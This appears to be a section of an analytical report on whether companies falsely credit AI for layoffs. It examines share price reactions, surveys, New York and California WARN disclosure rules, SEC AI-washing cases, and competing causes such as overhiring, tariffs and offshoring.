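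### Four share price reactions

If investors reward companies for crediting AI for layoffs, share prices should rise after those announcements. The table lists what happened after four of the best-known announcements of early 2026.

| Company and date | Role the company gave AI | Share price | Other news that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinterest, January 27 | AI teams would get the resources | Down 9.6% at the close | Restructuring charge of $35 million to $45 million |
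| UPS, January 27 | None | Up 4% at midday | Results above estimates and a surprise forecast of higher revenue |
| Dow, January 29 | One part of a plan to raise profits | Down 5.8% in the morning | $1.5 billion quarterly loss and a sales forecast 9% below estimates |
| Block, February 26 | Main reason for the cuts | Up 22% after hours | Higher quarterly profit and a better forecast for 2026 |

PPC Land reported the price change for Pinterest, CTV News for UPS, Reuters for Dow, and Reuters' *Jack Dorsey's Block to cut over 4,000 jobs as AI use expands* (2026) for Block. The changes cover different parts of the trading day, so their sizes are not strictly comparable.

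The other news could explain most of the pattern, since shares rose at the two companies that reported good results. Reuters reported that Dow expected first-quarter sales of $9.4 billion, below the $10.33 billion analysts had expected. A gap that large could lower a share price without any layoffs, although Dow's adjusted loss was smaller than analysts had expected. Shares of UPS's rival FedEx also rose, by 2.6%, so some of the UPS gain may have reflected better prospects for parcel carriers.

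Pinterest is the easiest of the four cases to interpret because it did not report quarterly results that day. Jeremy Goldman, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, told Singh that without clear savings or a path to more revenue from AI, the cuts looked "more defensive than strategic." Investors may also have taken the layoffs as a warning about sales, and in February Pinterest's executives acknowledged that revenue had fallen short.

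The jump in Block's share price most encourages other executives to credit AI, but the AI explanation may have had little to do with the jump. Reuters reported that analysts at the bank Truist thought investors hoped the smaller workforce would improve profit margins in 2026. Cutting nearly half the staff at a growing company would raise that hope whatever the reason. Block's adjusted profit had also risen to 65 cents a share from 47 cents a year earlier, and Fortune reported that the company now expected its profits to grow 54% in 2026.

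Jack Dorsey also conceded that Block had hired too many people during the pandemic. The shares were still up more than 22% before trading opened the next morning, according to Asianet Newsable's *Block Stock Rips Toward Best Day In 4 Years After Layoffs* (2026). This doesn't fit well with the theory that admitting to overhiring lowers a company's value. Investors may not mind past overhiring if the company is correcting it.

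A fair test would need to show how each company's shares would have moved if it had announced the same cuts on the same day with a different explanation. Four companies in different industries, each with its own financial news, can't show that.

### What larger samples show

Event studies reduce this problem by averaging share price movements over many announcements, usually after subtracting the market's overall movement. With enough companies, unrelated good and bad news should partly cancel out.

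In late 2025, Goldman Sachs analysts matched recent layoff announcements with earnings reports and share prices. Investors had traditionally welcomed layoffs presented as strategic restructuring and sold shares when the reason was falling sales or rising costs. Most of the recent increase in announcements came from companies that gave harmless-sounding reasons, such as restructuring driven by automation. Yet their shares fell by an average of 2%, Clifford reported, and companies that cited restructuring did even worse.

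The analysts concluded that investors didn't believe the explanations. At companies announcing layoffs, capital expenditure, debt and interest costs had grown faster than at others in their industries, and profits had grown more slowly. These figures suggest that many of the companies needed to save money, as critics of AI-washing argue. But the figures could also fit a company that borrowed to build data centers and then cut staff to protect its profits, in which case AI did play a part.

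Ma and his colleagues found an average return close to zero after AI-related layoff announcements. The reaction to more than half of the announcements was negative or near zero. Ma names Block, whose shares jumped 22%, as an exception.

A less careful count, by CNBC, has had more attention than it deserves, because its result could easily be chance. CNBC looked at 23 S&P 500 companies that had linked layoffs to AI. By May 15, 2026, shares in 13 of them were below their price on the day of the announcement, by an average of about 25%, according to Briefs (2026). If each share were equally likely to rise or fall, at least 13 of the 23 would fall about a third of the time.

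The losses also cover several months, so they may have other causes. Salesforce was down about 32%, but investors had been selling software shares generally. Fiverr, the online marketplace for freelancers, was down 54%, but it isn't in the S&P 500, so the description of the sample is loose.

The Goldman and Ma findings are good evidence that crediting AI doesn't reliably lift a share price, but weaker evidence that companies didn't blame AI to help their share price. An average fall of 2% could still be smaller than the fall these companies would have seen if they had admitted to weak demand. To measure the benefit of blaming AI, researchers would have to compare similar companies that made similar cuts but gave different reasons. Executives may also have acted on what they thought investors wanted, and Block's jump was easier to notice than an average near zero.

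### The Resume.org survey

The most quoted evidence that employers knowingly exaggerate AI's role is a survey by Resume.org, a site for job seekers. Of the 1,000 US hiring managers who responded in December 2025, 59% said their companies did this in some form, but accounts of the finding differ. HR Dive reports that the companies framed layoffs or hiring slowdowns as AI-driven "because it plays better with stakeholders" than giving financial constraints as the real reason. Resume.org's press release, *The Great Turnover* (2026), says the managers "emphasize AI" in their explanations.

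The difference matters because a company can emphasize AI without lying. The 59% combines 17% who said the description fitted their company exactly with 42% who said it fitted somewhat. "Somewhat" could cover both a company that invented an AI project and one that mentioned a real project first and its budget problems second. It could also cover a company that only froze hiring, since the finding isn't limited to layoffs.

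The managers' other answers suggest that companies exaggerated AI's role more often than they invented it. Only 9% said AI had fully replaced certain roles, but another 45% said it had partly reduced the need for new hires. The remaining 45% reported little or no effect. Even if every manager in that last group worked for a company that emphasized AI, at least 13% of all respondents would work for companies that both emphasized it and saw some effect on staffing.

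The sample may also not represent US employers, because the polling platform, Pollfish, finds respondents through the apps and websites they are already using. Resume.org screened them for knowledge of hiring decisions, but a manager who approves new hires may not know why the chief executive chose the wording of an announcement. The survey's wording also combines the emphasis on AI with a motive for it, so a manager whose company emphasized AI for another reason had no simple way to agree with only the first part.

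The survey supports the claim that many managers see an advantage in talking about AI, but it can't show what share of the cuts attributed to AI had other causes. Some coverage overstated the result, including The Biggish's report that 59% of firms admitted investors responded better to AI as an explanation than to economic pressure or pandemic overhiring. The finding is about "stakeholders," who include employees and customers, and it doesn't mention overhiring.

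### What blaming AI can cost

Blaming AI also has risks, which may explain why most employers don't do it. In the first 11 months of 2026, companies gave other reasons for 79% of the job cuts in the Challenger report. A company can get into legal trouble if it blames AI falsely, and it can upset its remaining employees even if the explanation is true.

Employees who remain after a layoff can often tell whether AI was the real reason for it, because they take over the work. Kara Dennison, a career adviser quoted in *The Great Turnover*, warned that trust "erodes quickly" when a company blames AI but workloads don't meaningfully change. LeadDev reports that AI-washing is already causing distrust among technology workers, whom companies depend on to make AI useful.

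Ma and his colleagues tried to measure this effect using millions of reviews that employees posted on Glassdoor. Comments about AI were much more negative than reviews in general, and those about job security were the most critical. Employees' opinion of AI fell sharply after their companies announced AI-related layoffs. Companies whose employees viewed AI more favorably also tended to be more productive. The optimism about AI that managers expressed on about 10,000 earnings calls had no significant link to productivity.

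Ma argues that AI layoffs therefore undermine the gains they are supposed to deliver. Employees' opinion of AI fell after the announcements, which is fairly direct evidence that the announcements affect how employees see AI. The link to productivity is less certain, because employees may like AI more at companies where it already works well. The results also do not separate the effect of blaming AI from the effect of losing colleagues, which would hurt morale under any explanation. Ma does not appear hostile to AI. In the Miami Herald's *As students protest artificial intelligence, Pitt professor cautions*, he warned against delaying its adoption.

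Glassdoor's own research shows a similar decline, with the positive share of AI-related reviews falling from 81% in 2019 to 43% in 2026, according to HRD's *Employee attitudes toward AI turn sharply negative*. Some of that decline probably reflects a change in who mentioned AI. The few employees who did so in 2019 were more likely to have chosen to work on it, while by 2026 many were writing about tools their employers had told them to use.

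Public opinion is another reason for caution about blaming AI. Ma cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which half of Americans feared that AI could put someone in their household out of work. A company that sells to consumers has to weigh that fear against what it hopes to gain from investors. But keeping quiet about AI offers limited protection. Rogelberg (2026) notes in *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it* that Amazon's layoffs raised concerns about AI even though the company attributed them to bureaucracy.

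ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines used to produce advanced chips, could easily have attributed its job cuts to AI but didn't. In January 2026 it announced about 1,700 cuts, roughly 4% of its workforce, mostly among managers in its technology and IT departments. It said its organization had become too slow and complicated, and that engineers wanted to spend more time on engineering. ASML reported record orders the same day, helped by demand for AI chips.

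ASML explained layoffs at a healthy business without saying that software had replaced anyone. But it is a weak counterexample to the investor motive, because it had no fall in demand to hide. UPS is a better counterexample, because it told investors it was giving up a large part of its business with its biggest customer, and its shares rose.

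## What companies must tell governments about AI layoffs

Executives can largely choose how to explain a layoff to investors, but the law sets out what a WARN notice must contain. In March 2025 New York became the first state to ask employers in these notices whether technology had contributed to the job cuts. The answers could have shown whether companies give the government the same explanation they give shareholders, but no employer named technology as a reason in the first 11 months.

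### How the notices work

The federal WARN Act requires employers with at least 100 full-time employees to give 60 days' written notice of a plant closing or mass layoff, according to *SB 951* (2026), an analysis for state legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A mass layoff means at least 500 full-time employees at one site, or at least 50 if they make up a third of the full-time staff there. The notice gives people time to find other work or retrain. The reason for the layoff hardly matters for that purpose, so WARN notices were never a good source on why layoffs happen.

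New York's rules are stricter. Employers there must give 90 days' notice, and a layoff of at least 25 full-time employees triggers this requirement if they make up at least a third of the staff at the site (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*).

In January 2025, New York Governor Kathy Hochul proposed that employers disclose AI-related layoffs in their WARN Act notices, according to *NY Proposes AI Layoff Disclosure Rule Under WARN Act* (Maurer, 2025). Two months later, the state's Labor Department added a checkbox to its form for job losses related to "technological innovation or automation." An employer that ticks it is then asked on a second screen whether the reason was AI or another technology, according to TheWrap's *New York Becomes First State to Require Employers Disclose When Layoffs Are Due to AI*.

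Lawyers disagree about whether employers have to answer. Gutstein and Uddin call the checkbox mandatory. But the legal news site National Law Review points out that New York never amended the WARN statute to include the question, which leaves the duty to answer unclear. The state hasn't clearly defined "technological innovation or automation" either.

### 162 employers and no ticked boxes

By early 2026 New York had received more than 750 layoff notices from 162 employers, covering nearly 28,300 workers, and none gave AI as the reason, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026) reported that Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley were among the employers that left the box for AI blank.

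*These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reported on December 3 that no New York notice had cited AI "in the year since" the state added the checkbox. But the checkbox was more than 20 months old by then, so Giella may have been relying on the earlier count. The date of the count matters because about two thirds of the job cuts that employers nationwide have attributed to AI since March 2025 came after January 2026.

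The state publishes a reason for each newer notice, but the reasons can be uninformative. On November 30 the state posted a notice from the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges covering 731 workers, and Money Tracker Daily's *Weil, Gotshal & Manges Layoffs in New York* (2026) lists the reason as "Other."

### Why nobody ticked the box

The simplest explanation is that technology didn't cause these layoffs. Employers gave other reasons in their notices, such as economic circumstances, lost contracts, bankruptcy and relocation, according to National Law Review. Amazon left the box blank, which also fits its public emphasis on bureaucracy.

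Chance could account for some of the result. Employers attributed 4.5% of the job cuts announced nationwide in 2025 to AI, but a few large employers made most of those cuts, so the share of employers citing AI was probably much smaller. If each of the 162 employers in New York had a 1% chance of citing AI, there would be about a one in five chance that none of them did. At 4.5% each, that chance would be less than one in a thousand.

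However, the box covers all automation, not just AI. Self-service kiosks, sorting machines or new payroll programs likely contributed to some of the 28,300 job cuts at the 162 employers, so at least some employers probably left the box blank out of habit or caution.

Companies have reasons to be cautious about ticking the box. Someone with authority to bind the company must sign the notice and attest to it, according to Littler's *Governor Hochul Seeks to Expand New York WARN Notice Requirements*. A chief executive can tell investors that AI is "changing how we work" without committing to anything, but a ticked box is a definite statement that a union or a former employee's lawyer could quote. Sarah Rodehorst, who runs a human resources software company, told Bloomberg that blaming AI carried "real reputational risk," according to Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify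 Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025).

The wording also lets employers leave out some cuts in which AI played a part. "Related to" is broad enough to include layoffs made in anticipation of AI and cuts made to pay for it, but the phrase is undefined, so a company can choose a narrower reading that excludes both.

Other layoffs are never reported on the form. New York's notices cover only jobs in the state, so they leave out most of the layoffs at a company based elsewhere. They also leave out layoffs below the state's size thresholds. In July 2026 a nurses' union said that Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx had laid off 12 nurses as a direct result of an AI-powered system, according to TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026). Even if the hospital agreed that AI was the cause, 12 people are too few to count as a mass layoff.

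The zero is therefore weak evidence of how many jobs AI has replaced, and better evidence that the checkbox doesn't work. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what counts and whether companies must answer.

### California's law

On September 30, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 951, which requires much more detail than New York does. It applies when an employer already has to give notice under California's own WARN law, which covers sites with at least 75 employees and layoffs of at least 50 people within 30 days. If AI or other automation caused the layoff "in whole or in substantial part," the employer must state:

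- how many of the layoffs are substantially due to automation, and in which occupations and locations;
- which of the workers' job functions the technology will take over;
- what type of AI system or other technology it is.

The notice must also have a line at the top identifying it as a notice of "technology displacement." The state will publish summaries of these notices and a quarterly statewide total. Giella reports that the law takes effect in July 2027, but the signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), sets no effective date. Without one, a California law normally takes effect on the following January 1.

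An employer that attributes a layoff to AI, as Block did, will have to list the occupations and job functions if the layoff is large enough to require notice in California.

Legislators weakened the bill before they passed it. An early version required 90 days' notice and applied to cuts affecting as few as 25 workers, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins. A later version would have given displaced workers at larger employers the first chance at other jobs in the company, and required employers to name the developer or seller of the AI system. It would also have required employers to report when they permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI. The final law replaces that last requirement with a state report on AI and hiring, due by January 2028.

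In June the bill applied only to layoffs caused "in whole" by AI or automation. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association that opposed the bill, argued that it was nearly impossible to establish that AI was the whole cause, and pointed to New York's figure of zero. The committee agreed that hardly any layoff has a single cause and broadened the bill by adding "in substantial part." The final law doesn't define that phrase, so employers will have to decide whether AI's part in a layoff was substantial.

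The penalties are mainly for failing to give notice. A California employer that gives none can owe each worker up to 60 days' back pay, plus a civil penalty of up to $500 a day, or $30,000 over 60 days. SB 951 left these provisions unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026). The civil penalty is for violating the part of the law that requires notice to officials, and the AI questions are in a different part. An employer that files on time but leaves out AI might therefore owe nothing, unless a court treats an incomplete notice as no notice.

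California's Labor Commissioner can check the answers by examining an employer's books and records during an investigation. Those might show when a company bought an AI system and how it planned to use the system. But someone would first have to suspect that the notice was wrong.

### Other laws and bills

Connecticut also passed a law in 2026, and proposals are pending in New York and Congress.

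| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What employers report, or would report |
|---|---|---|
| New York checkbox | In use since March 2025 | Whether technology contributed to a mass layoff, and which kind |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | In effect since October 2026 | Whether job cuts in WARN notices are connected to AI or other technological change |
| California SB 951 | Signed September 30, 2026 | Jobs, tasks and type of technology, if automation was a substantial cause |
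| New York AI Labor Information Act | Passed by both houses in June 2026 | AI's effects on hiring and business practices, every year |
| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Introduced in both houses of Congress | AI-related layoffs at companies and federal agencies |

New York's AI Labor Information Act would cover businesses with more than 50 employees (The Post-Journal, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*, 2026). Annual reports under the act could include hiring freezes and cuts too small to require a WARN notice. In late August, its sponsors and several unions were still urging Governor Hochul to sign it (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026). Giella's December overview doesn't mention it among the state's rules. Hochul was also preparing her own proposals on jobs lost to AI (LaMantia, *State warns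 AI poses threat to office jobs mostly held by women*, 2026).

Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the federal bill in 2025, and three House members from both parties introduced a version in June 2026. The Labor Department would compile the companies' reports and publish the results. That would solve the problem of layoffs spread across many states, but the department would still depend on employers to decide which layoffs were related to AI. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its session ends in early January, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

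### What securities law adds

Listed companies also have to explain some layoffs to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. When a company commits to a layoff plan that will involve a material charge, it generally has four business days to file a report describing the plan and what led to it. Securities law also prohibits companies from misleading investors about important facts. A chief executive could break the law by knowingly telling investors that AI had replaced 1,000 people who were actually laid off because sales fell.

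In securities law, "AI-washing" usually means exaggerating what a company's AI can do, and the SEC has punished companies for it. The SEC settled its first such cases in March 2024 with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, which paid a combined $400,000. Delphia had claimed to use its clients' data in AI-driven investing, but it had not built the system it described.

Two cases from 2025 are more relevant to layoffs, because they were about whether companies had overstated how much human work their software replaced. In January the SEC found that Presto Automation had misled investors about its system for taking drive-through orders. Presto had claimed that the system eliminated the need for human order takers, but most orders needed human help. In April the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. They alleged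 that he raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when contract workers in the Philippines did much of the work by hand.

None of these cases was about a company's reasons for a layoff, which would be harder to prove. An investigator can count how many orders a machine took without help, but would need internal emails or testimony to show why executives cut 1,000 jobs. Federal law also protects many forecasts if the company warns investors what could go wrong, and much of what executives say about anticipatory layoffs is a forecast. Shareholders who sue must show that the false statement cost them money, and share prices barely move on average after AI-related layoff announcements. The shareholder suit against Pinterest avoids some of these problems because it is about tariffs, not the reasons for the layoffs.

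WARN notices could help in such a case. If a company told investors that AI had already taken over certain jobs but left AI out of its notice for the same layoff, lawyers could ask which account was true. A box left blank on a New York notice would be weak evidence because it is unclear what the question covers, but a company would find it harder to explain leaving AI out of a California notice.

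### What employers would have to answer

A better rule would require every employer to answer the same questions. California requires extra information only from employers that name automation as a substantial cause, which gives them a reason not to name it. In arguing against SB 951, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group complained that the June version put a heavier burden on AI-related layoffs than on other layoffs of the same size. That objection also matters to anyone who wants employers to answer honestly.

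Employers should also be able to give more than one reason for a layoff and estimate how many jobs each accounts for. The form should separately count jobs whose work an AI system already does, jobs a system is expected to take over, and jobs cut to pay for AI. A company that cut jobs because it expected AI to replace them could then report that accurately, without having to choose between "automation" and "not automation." For work already automated, the company could add when the system started and how much of the work it does unaided.

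Employers would still be describing their own motives, so it might be most useful to ask them a year later whether they have hired anyone, or paid a contractor, to do the same work. Their answers would also be easier to check. Employers already file payroll records with the states for unemployment insurance, and in May 2026 Newsom ordered California's employment department to use unemployment insurance data to track AI's effects on jobs. Payroll records could show whether a company's workforce grew back after a layoff, but most states would need to start collecting workers' occupations to see whether the same jobs had returned.

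## Pandemic overhiring, tariffs, offshoring and other causes

Anyone who calls a layoff AI-washing is claiming that something other than AI caused it. Critics usually suggest that the company hired too many people during the pandemic, faces higher costs from tariffs, or is moving the work to a cheaper country. These explanations need evidence as much as the AI explanation does, and each fits some employers much better than others.

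### Pandemic overhiring

During the pandemic people shopped, worked and entertained themselves online far more than before, and technology companies hired as if this would last. Meta grew from about 45,000 employees at the end of 2019 to 86,000 three years later, according to its annual reports, while Google's parent company, Alphabet, grew from about 119,000 to 190,000. When growth slowed, many companies had more people than they needed. Technology companies worldwide have cut more than 700,000 jobs since the start of 2022, according to the tracking site Layoffs.fyi.

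Amazon grew even faster. In a 2022 statement to shareholders, Amazon (2022) listed among its achievements more than 750,000 full- and part-time US jobs created since the start of the pandemic. The table shows its worldwide workforce at the end of each year, using figures from Notesmatic up to 2022 and from Bullfincher's *Amazon.com's Number of Employees* after that. (Bullfincher labels each figure one year late, which the table corrects.)

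| Year | Employees | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 798,000 | |
| 2020 | 1,298,000 | +63% |
| 2021 | 1,608,000 | +24% |
| 2022 | 1,541,000 | −4% |
| 2023 | 1,525,000 | −1% |
| 2024 | 1,556,000 | +2% |
| 2025 | 1,576,000 | +1% |

These figures are weaker evidence of overhiring in Amazon's offices than they look. Amazon added 810,000 people in two years, more than twice its corporate workforce, so most of them must have worked in warehouses and delivery. By the end of 2025, its total headcount was only 2% below its peak, so the company as a whole had kept most of its pandemic growth in headcount.

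Data on Amazon's corporate workforce are much less complete. According to GeekWire, Amazon last gave a public figure in early 2023, of about 350,000, and news reports were still using it three years later. CRN counts 57,000 corporate layoffs since late 2022, or 16% of that figure. If the corporate workforce doubled during the pandemic, as the rest of the company did, the layoffs reversed about a third of the growth. Overhiring could then easily explain them, but nobody outside Amazon knows whether the corporate workforce grew that fast.

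Press accounts often attributed the layoffs to pandemic overhiring. When Amazon announced its October 2025 cuts, Fortune (2025) wrote that the company still seemed to be trying to get the size of its workforce right. Chain Store Age cited a Reuters report that the cuts were partly meant to correct pandemic overstaffing, and *Amazon cuts more corporate jobs in post-pandemic downsize* (Hallam, 2026) described the January round similarly. But GeekWire reported that Jassy had blamed a decade of growth, and Andy Challenger also spoke of "over-hiring over the last decade" in the technology industry. A company that keeps adding layers as it grows may need to cut repeatedly, rather than just once as it could after a two-year hiring spree.

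### What interest rates changed

Higher interest rates made surplus staff more expensive to keep. The US Federal Reserve raised its main rate from near zero in early 2022 to more than 5% by mid-2023.

Suppose a company can spend $1 million on engineers whose product will bring in $1.2 million four years later. If money in the bank earns nothing, hiring them is a good decision. At 5% interest, the company could leave the $1 million in the bank and have about $1.22 million after four years, so it does better by not hiring. A rise in interest rates matters most for projects that pay off far in the future, and technology companies had many of these in 2021.

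Interest rates explain the layoffs of 2022 and 2023 better than those of 2026. By the end of 2025, the Federal Reserve had lowered its rate to between 3.5% and 3.75%. At 3.75%, the $1 million in the bank would grow to only $1.16 million, and hiring the engineers would make sense again. But rates were far above those of 2021, so projects with smaller or later returns would still have looked unattractive.

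### How long overhiring can explain layoffs

A staff surplus shrinks when a company doesn't replace people who leave, and when the business grows. Suppose a company has 125 employees and enough work for 100. If 10% of them leave each year and it replaces nobody, it will have about 113 after one year and 101 after two. If the business also grows by 10% a year, it will need 110 people after one year, which nearly eliminates the surplus. A growing company that hired too many people in 2021 and stopped hiring in 2022 should therefore have had about the right number by 2024.

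Overhiring alone seems a weak explanation for layoffs in 2026. If companies were only correcting past overhiring, their cuts should have been shrinking. But US technology companies announced 154,445 job cuts in 2025, 15% more than in 2024, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas.

A company can stay overstaffed for longer if it grows slowly or keeps hiring. Attrition may also leave one team short of people while another has too little to do. Block had cut jobs in several smaller rounds since 2024, but Dorsey conceded in 2026 that it had hired too many people, so he evidently didn't think those cuts had solved the problem.

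The number of people a company needs also depends on its tools. If a product needed ten engineers in 2022 and needs seven in 2026 because AI writes much of the code, three are now surplus. The company hired the right number in 2022 and AI created the surplus, though a critic could call this overhiring because the company now employs more people than it needs.

### Tariffs

A tariff is a tax on imports, and the importer usually pays it. Suppose a manufacturer buys $10 million of foreign parts a year and a new tariff adds 10%, or $1 million, to the bill. If it can pass only half of that on to customers, it must absorb the other $500,000, which might be the cost of five employees at $100,000 each. To save that much, it may lay people off or leave jobs unfilled.

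Uncertainty about tariffs can reduce hiring even before a company pays a higher one. Hiring, training and dismissing people are all expensive, so an employer that doesn't know next year's costs has a reason to wait. In early 2026 the Supreme Court struck down about two thirds of the new tariffs, and President Trump announced replacements the same day, according to PBS. In October, Maria Monroe (2026) of the Washington Center for Equitable Growth, a research group, warned in *An end to summer tariff peace threatens U.S. economic growth* that a calmer period was over.

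Tariffs can also create jobs by protecting American producers from foreign competitors. In December 2025, Johannes Matschke and Mariia Dzholos of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City estimated which effect had been larger. They compared 25 sectors whose dependence on imports ranged from 3% for finance to 22% for vehicles and parts. Job growth in 2025 had fallen further below its 2022–23 average in sectors that depended more on imports.

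Matschke and Dzholos estimated that without tariffs, employers would have added 19,000 more jobs a month from January through August 2025. That is a fifth of the slowdown in job growth, which fell from 170,000 a month in 2024 to 75,000. The estimate is very uncertain, and they could not rule out that tariffs had no direct effect. It also covers only the direct effect, so it would miss any slowdown caused by tariffs making all companies more cautious, including those that import nothing.

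Other estimates are less reliable. A think tank led by former vice president Mike Pence, who opposes the tariffs, blamed them for the loss of 89,000 manufacturing jobs in ten months (Curl, 2026, *Trump's 'Liberation Day' Tariffs Failed to Revive Manufacturing, New Report Finds*). But manufacturers had already been shrinking their workforces before Trump announced the tariffs in April 2025. Fortune reported in January that Mark Zandi, chief economist at Moody's Analytics, only partly blamed tariffs for a stagnating job market (Ma, 2026).

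Even the Kansas City Fed's central estimate of 19,000 jobs a month, or 152,000 over eight months, far exceeds the number of job cuts attributed to tariffs in the Challenger report. Employers attributed 7,908 cuts to tariffs in all of 2025, about a seventh of the number they attributed to AI.

Much of the gap probably comes from unfilled jobs and small, unannounced layoffs, which the Challenger report leaves out. Tariffs often lead to these because they tend to affect many companies a little.

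Some job cuts caused by tariffs are probably listed under other reasons. Retailers announced 92,989 job cuts in 2025, almost 12 times the number listed under tariffs. Challenger, Gray & Christmas named tariff uncertainty among retailers' problems, along with higher prices and changes in consumer spending. A retailer whose costs rise because of tariffs can truthfully say that it is cutting costs or responding to economic conditions, which also avoids angering the White House.

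The figures therefore don't show that AI eliminated more jobs than tariffs did in 2025. They also don't make tariffs a good explanation for most of the layoffs companies blamed on AI. *Tariff policies in 2025 increased input costs for key U.S. industries* (Monroe, 2026) found that import costs were heaviest in a handful of industries. Technology companies, however, have made most of the AI-attributed cuts. Software companies import little, but tariffs can still affect them through their customers, as they did at Pinterest when retailers cut advertising. The Kansas City Fed's method isn't designed to measure that effect.

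### Offshoring and Qantas

A company that moves work to a country with lower wages still needs people to do it. If it blames AI for the layoffs at home, that claim is easier to disprove than most, because outsiders can look for the new employees.

On November 10, 2026, the Australian airline Qantas announced that it would cut about 850 jobs over the coming years under a deal with the consulting firm Accenture. The first cuts, due by mid-2027, would be in finance, procurement, human resources and marketing. Accenture's staff in India would take over most of the work, with some remaining in Australia, according to Information Age's *Qantas to axe 850 jobs in AI overhaul* (2026). Qantas said that AI and automation would further transform these functions later.

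Qantas chief executive Vanessa Hudson emphasized AI when she explained the decision to employees. She wrote that the scale and speed of change were "unprecedented" and that "standing still is not an option for us," according to The New Daily's *Union slams 'chilling' Qantas decision to cut 850 jobs* (2026). She also said the changes would make Qantas more efficient.

The Australian Services Union, which represents the affected employees, accused Qantas of "using AI to launder their cuts to Australian jobs" (Jose and Chen, 2026, *Australian companies face 'AI washing' claims after wave of job cuts, offshoring*). Qantas did not respond to the charge of AI-washing, but a spokesperson said the airline would keep consulting unions and was focused on supporting employees and finding them other roles.

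The union also had reason to distrust the company. In August, the Australian Financial Review had reported that up to 1,000 Qantas jobs could go to India. Information Age reported at the time that Qantas confirmed it was talking to Accenture but denied planning job losses. The union said Qantas had also told it directly that the company had no plans to move jobs offshore. But the union has not been consistent about AI either. According to Australian Aviation (2026), it said during a dispute in February that Qantas had refused to protect employees from losing their jobs to AI, and added, "now we know why."

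Uri Gal, a professor at the University of Sydney Business School, told Jose and Chen that Qantas's plan looked like conventional outsourcing. He asked why Qantas first had to transfer the work to other employees if AI was making the jobs redundant.

Outsourcing may make automation easier. Accenture does similar work for many companies, so it may be better than an airline at standardizing and then automating that work. If it expects AI to reduce its own costs in a few years, it can also offer Qantas a lower price now. AI could then be part of the reason for the deal even though people in India will do most of the work at first. If Qantas published how many Accenture employees work on its account over time, a falling number would support this explanation.

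Until then, lower wages and pressure on profits explain the plan better. Qantas's net profit fell 19.8% to A$1.3 billion in the year to June 2026, although revenue rose. High fuel prices alone reduced its profit by A$420 million. If each of the 850 jobs cost A$130,000 a year and Accenture did the same work for half that, Qantas would save about A$55 million a year. That is only about an eighth of what it lost to high fuel prices, but Qantas has little control over those.

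Other Australian companies have made similar arrangements. The telecommunications company Telstra has a seven-year, A$700 million joint venture with Accenture for AI and automation, and the supermarket chain Coles announced an Accenture partnership in August that came with hundreds of redundancies, according to Maguire (2026). Telstra has cut jobs from its joint venture and moved some of the work to India. Jose and Chen report that other companies have cut staff in Australia while expanding in India, the Philippines and Vietnam, without mentioning AI.

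US employers almost never cite offshoring as the reason for a layoff. The Challenger report for 2025 lists only 20 of 1.2 million job cuts under international relocation. The true number is surely much higher, since a company can announce layoffs in one country and hire in another without connecting the two. As a result, readers can't tell from the report how many AI-attributed cuts were really offshoring.

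### Weak demand and fewer managers

A company that sells less usually needs fewer people, as Dow's downturn and UPS's lost parcels showed. The Challenger report's category for market and economic conditions doesn't isolate weak demand, because it can cover high interest rates, tariffs and a bad year in one industry. Weak demand can't explain layoffs at companies that were growing strongly, such as Amazon and Block.

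Amazon was one of several companies that had cut managers in recent years, according to Bloomberg Law. This appeals to executives because a company needs far fewer managers when each one supervises more people. If every manager supervises five people, 1,000 employees need 200 managers, who need 40 managers, who need another 8. If every manager supervises eight people, the three layers shrink from 248 managers to 143. A company can do this without new technology. AI may make it easier by taking over routine reports and scheduling, but that doesn't mean one person can supervise eight others well.

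### When causes combine

AI can change which jobs a company cuts without changing how many. Suppose rising costs lead a company with five departments of equal size to cut 100 jobs. Without AI, it would cut 20 from each. Because it has a chatbot that can answer customers' questions, it instead cuts 60 from customer service and 10 from each of the others.

In that case, AI has eliminated 40 jobs in customer service and saved 40 elsewhere. Most of the people laid off from customer service would be right to blame AI, even though it had not increased the total number of layoffs.

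In other cases AI increases the total, and the size of the increase depends on what the company would have done without AI. Suppose a company has surplus staff, starts using AI and cuts 100 jobs. The table shows what it would have done without AI in each situation.

| | No surplus staff | Surplus staff |
|---|---|---|
| **Without AI** | 0 cuts | 70 cuts |
| **With AI** | 50 cuts | 100 cuts |

Without AI, the company would still have cut 70 of the 100 jobs, so AI added 30 cuts. But AI would have led to 50 cuts even if the company had never overhired. Both 30 and 50 are correct measures of AI's effect. They differ because the company would have cut 20 of the jobs for either reason alone, and there is no obvious rule for assigning those 20 to one cause. The Challenger report would list all 100 under a single reason, so its count of AI job cuts would be too high by at least 50 or too low by at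 least 30.

At another company, layoffs might happen only if sales fall and AI can do some of the work. A profitable employer might keep people whose work AI could do, to avoid the disruption of a layoff. An employer with falling sales but no AI might still need all its workers. If a company cuts 100 jobs only because it has both falling sales and AI, removing either cause would save all 100. It would then be a mistake to single out either AI or weak sales as the real reason.

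AI's share of the layoffs also depends on the period measured. If the company would have cut the same 100 jobs a year later without AI, AI caused all of this year's layoffs but did not increase the two-year total.

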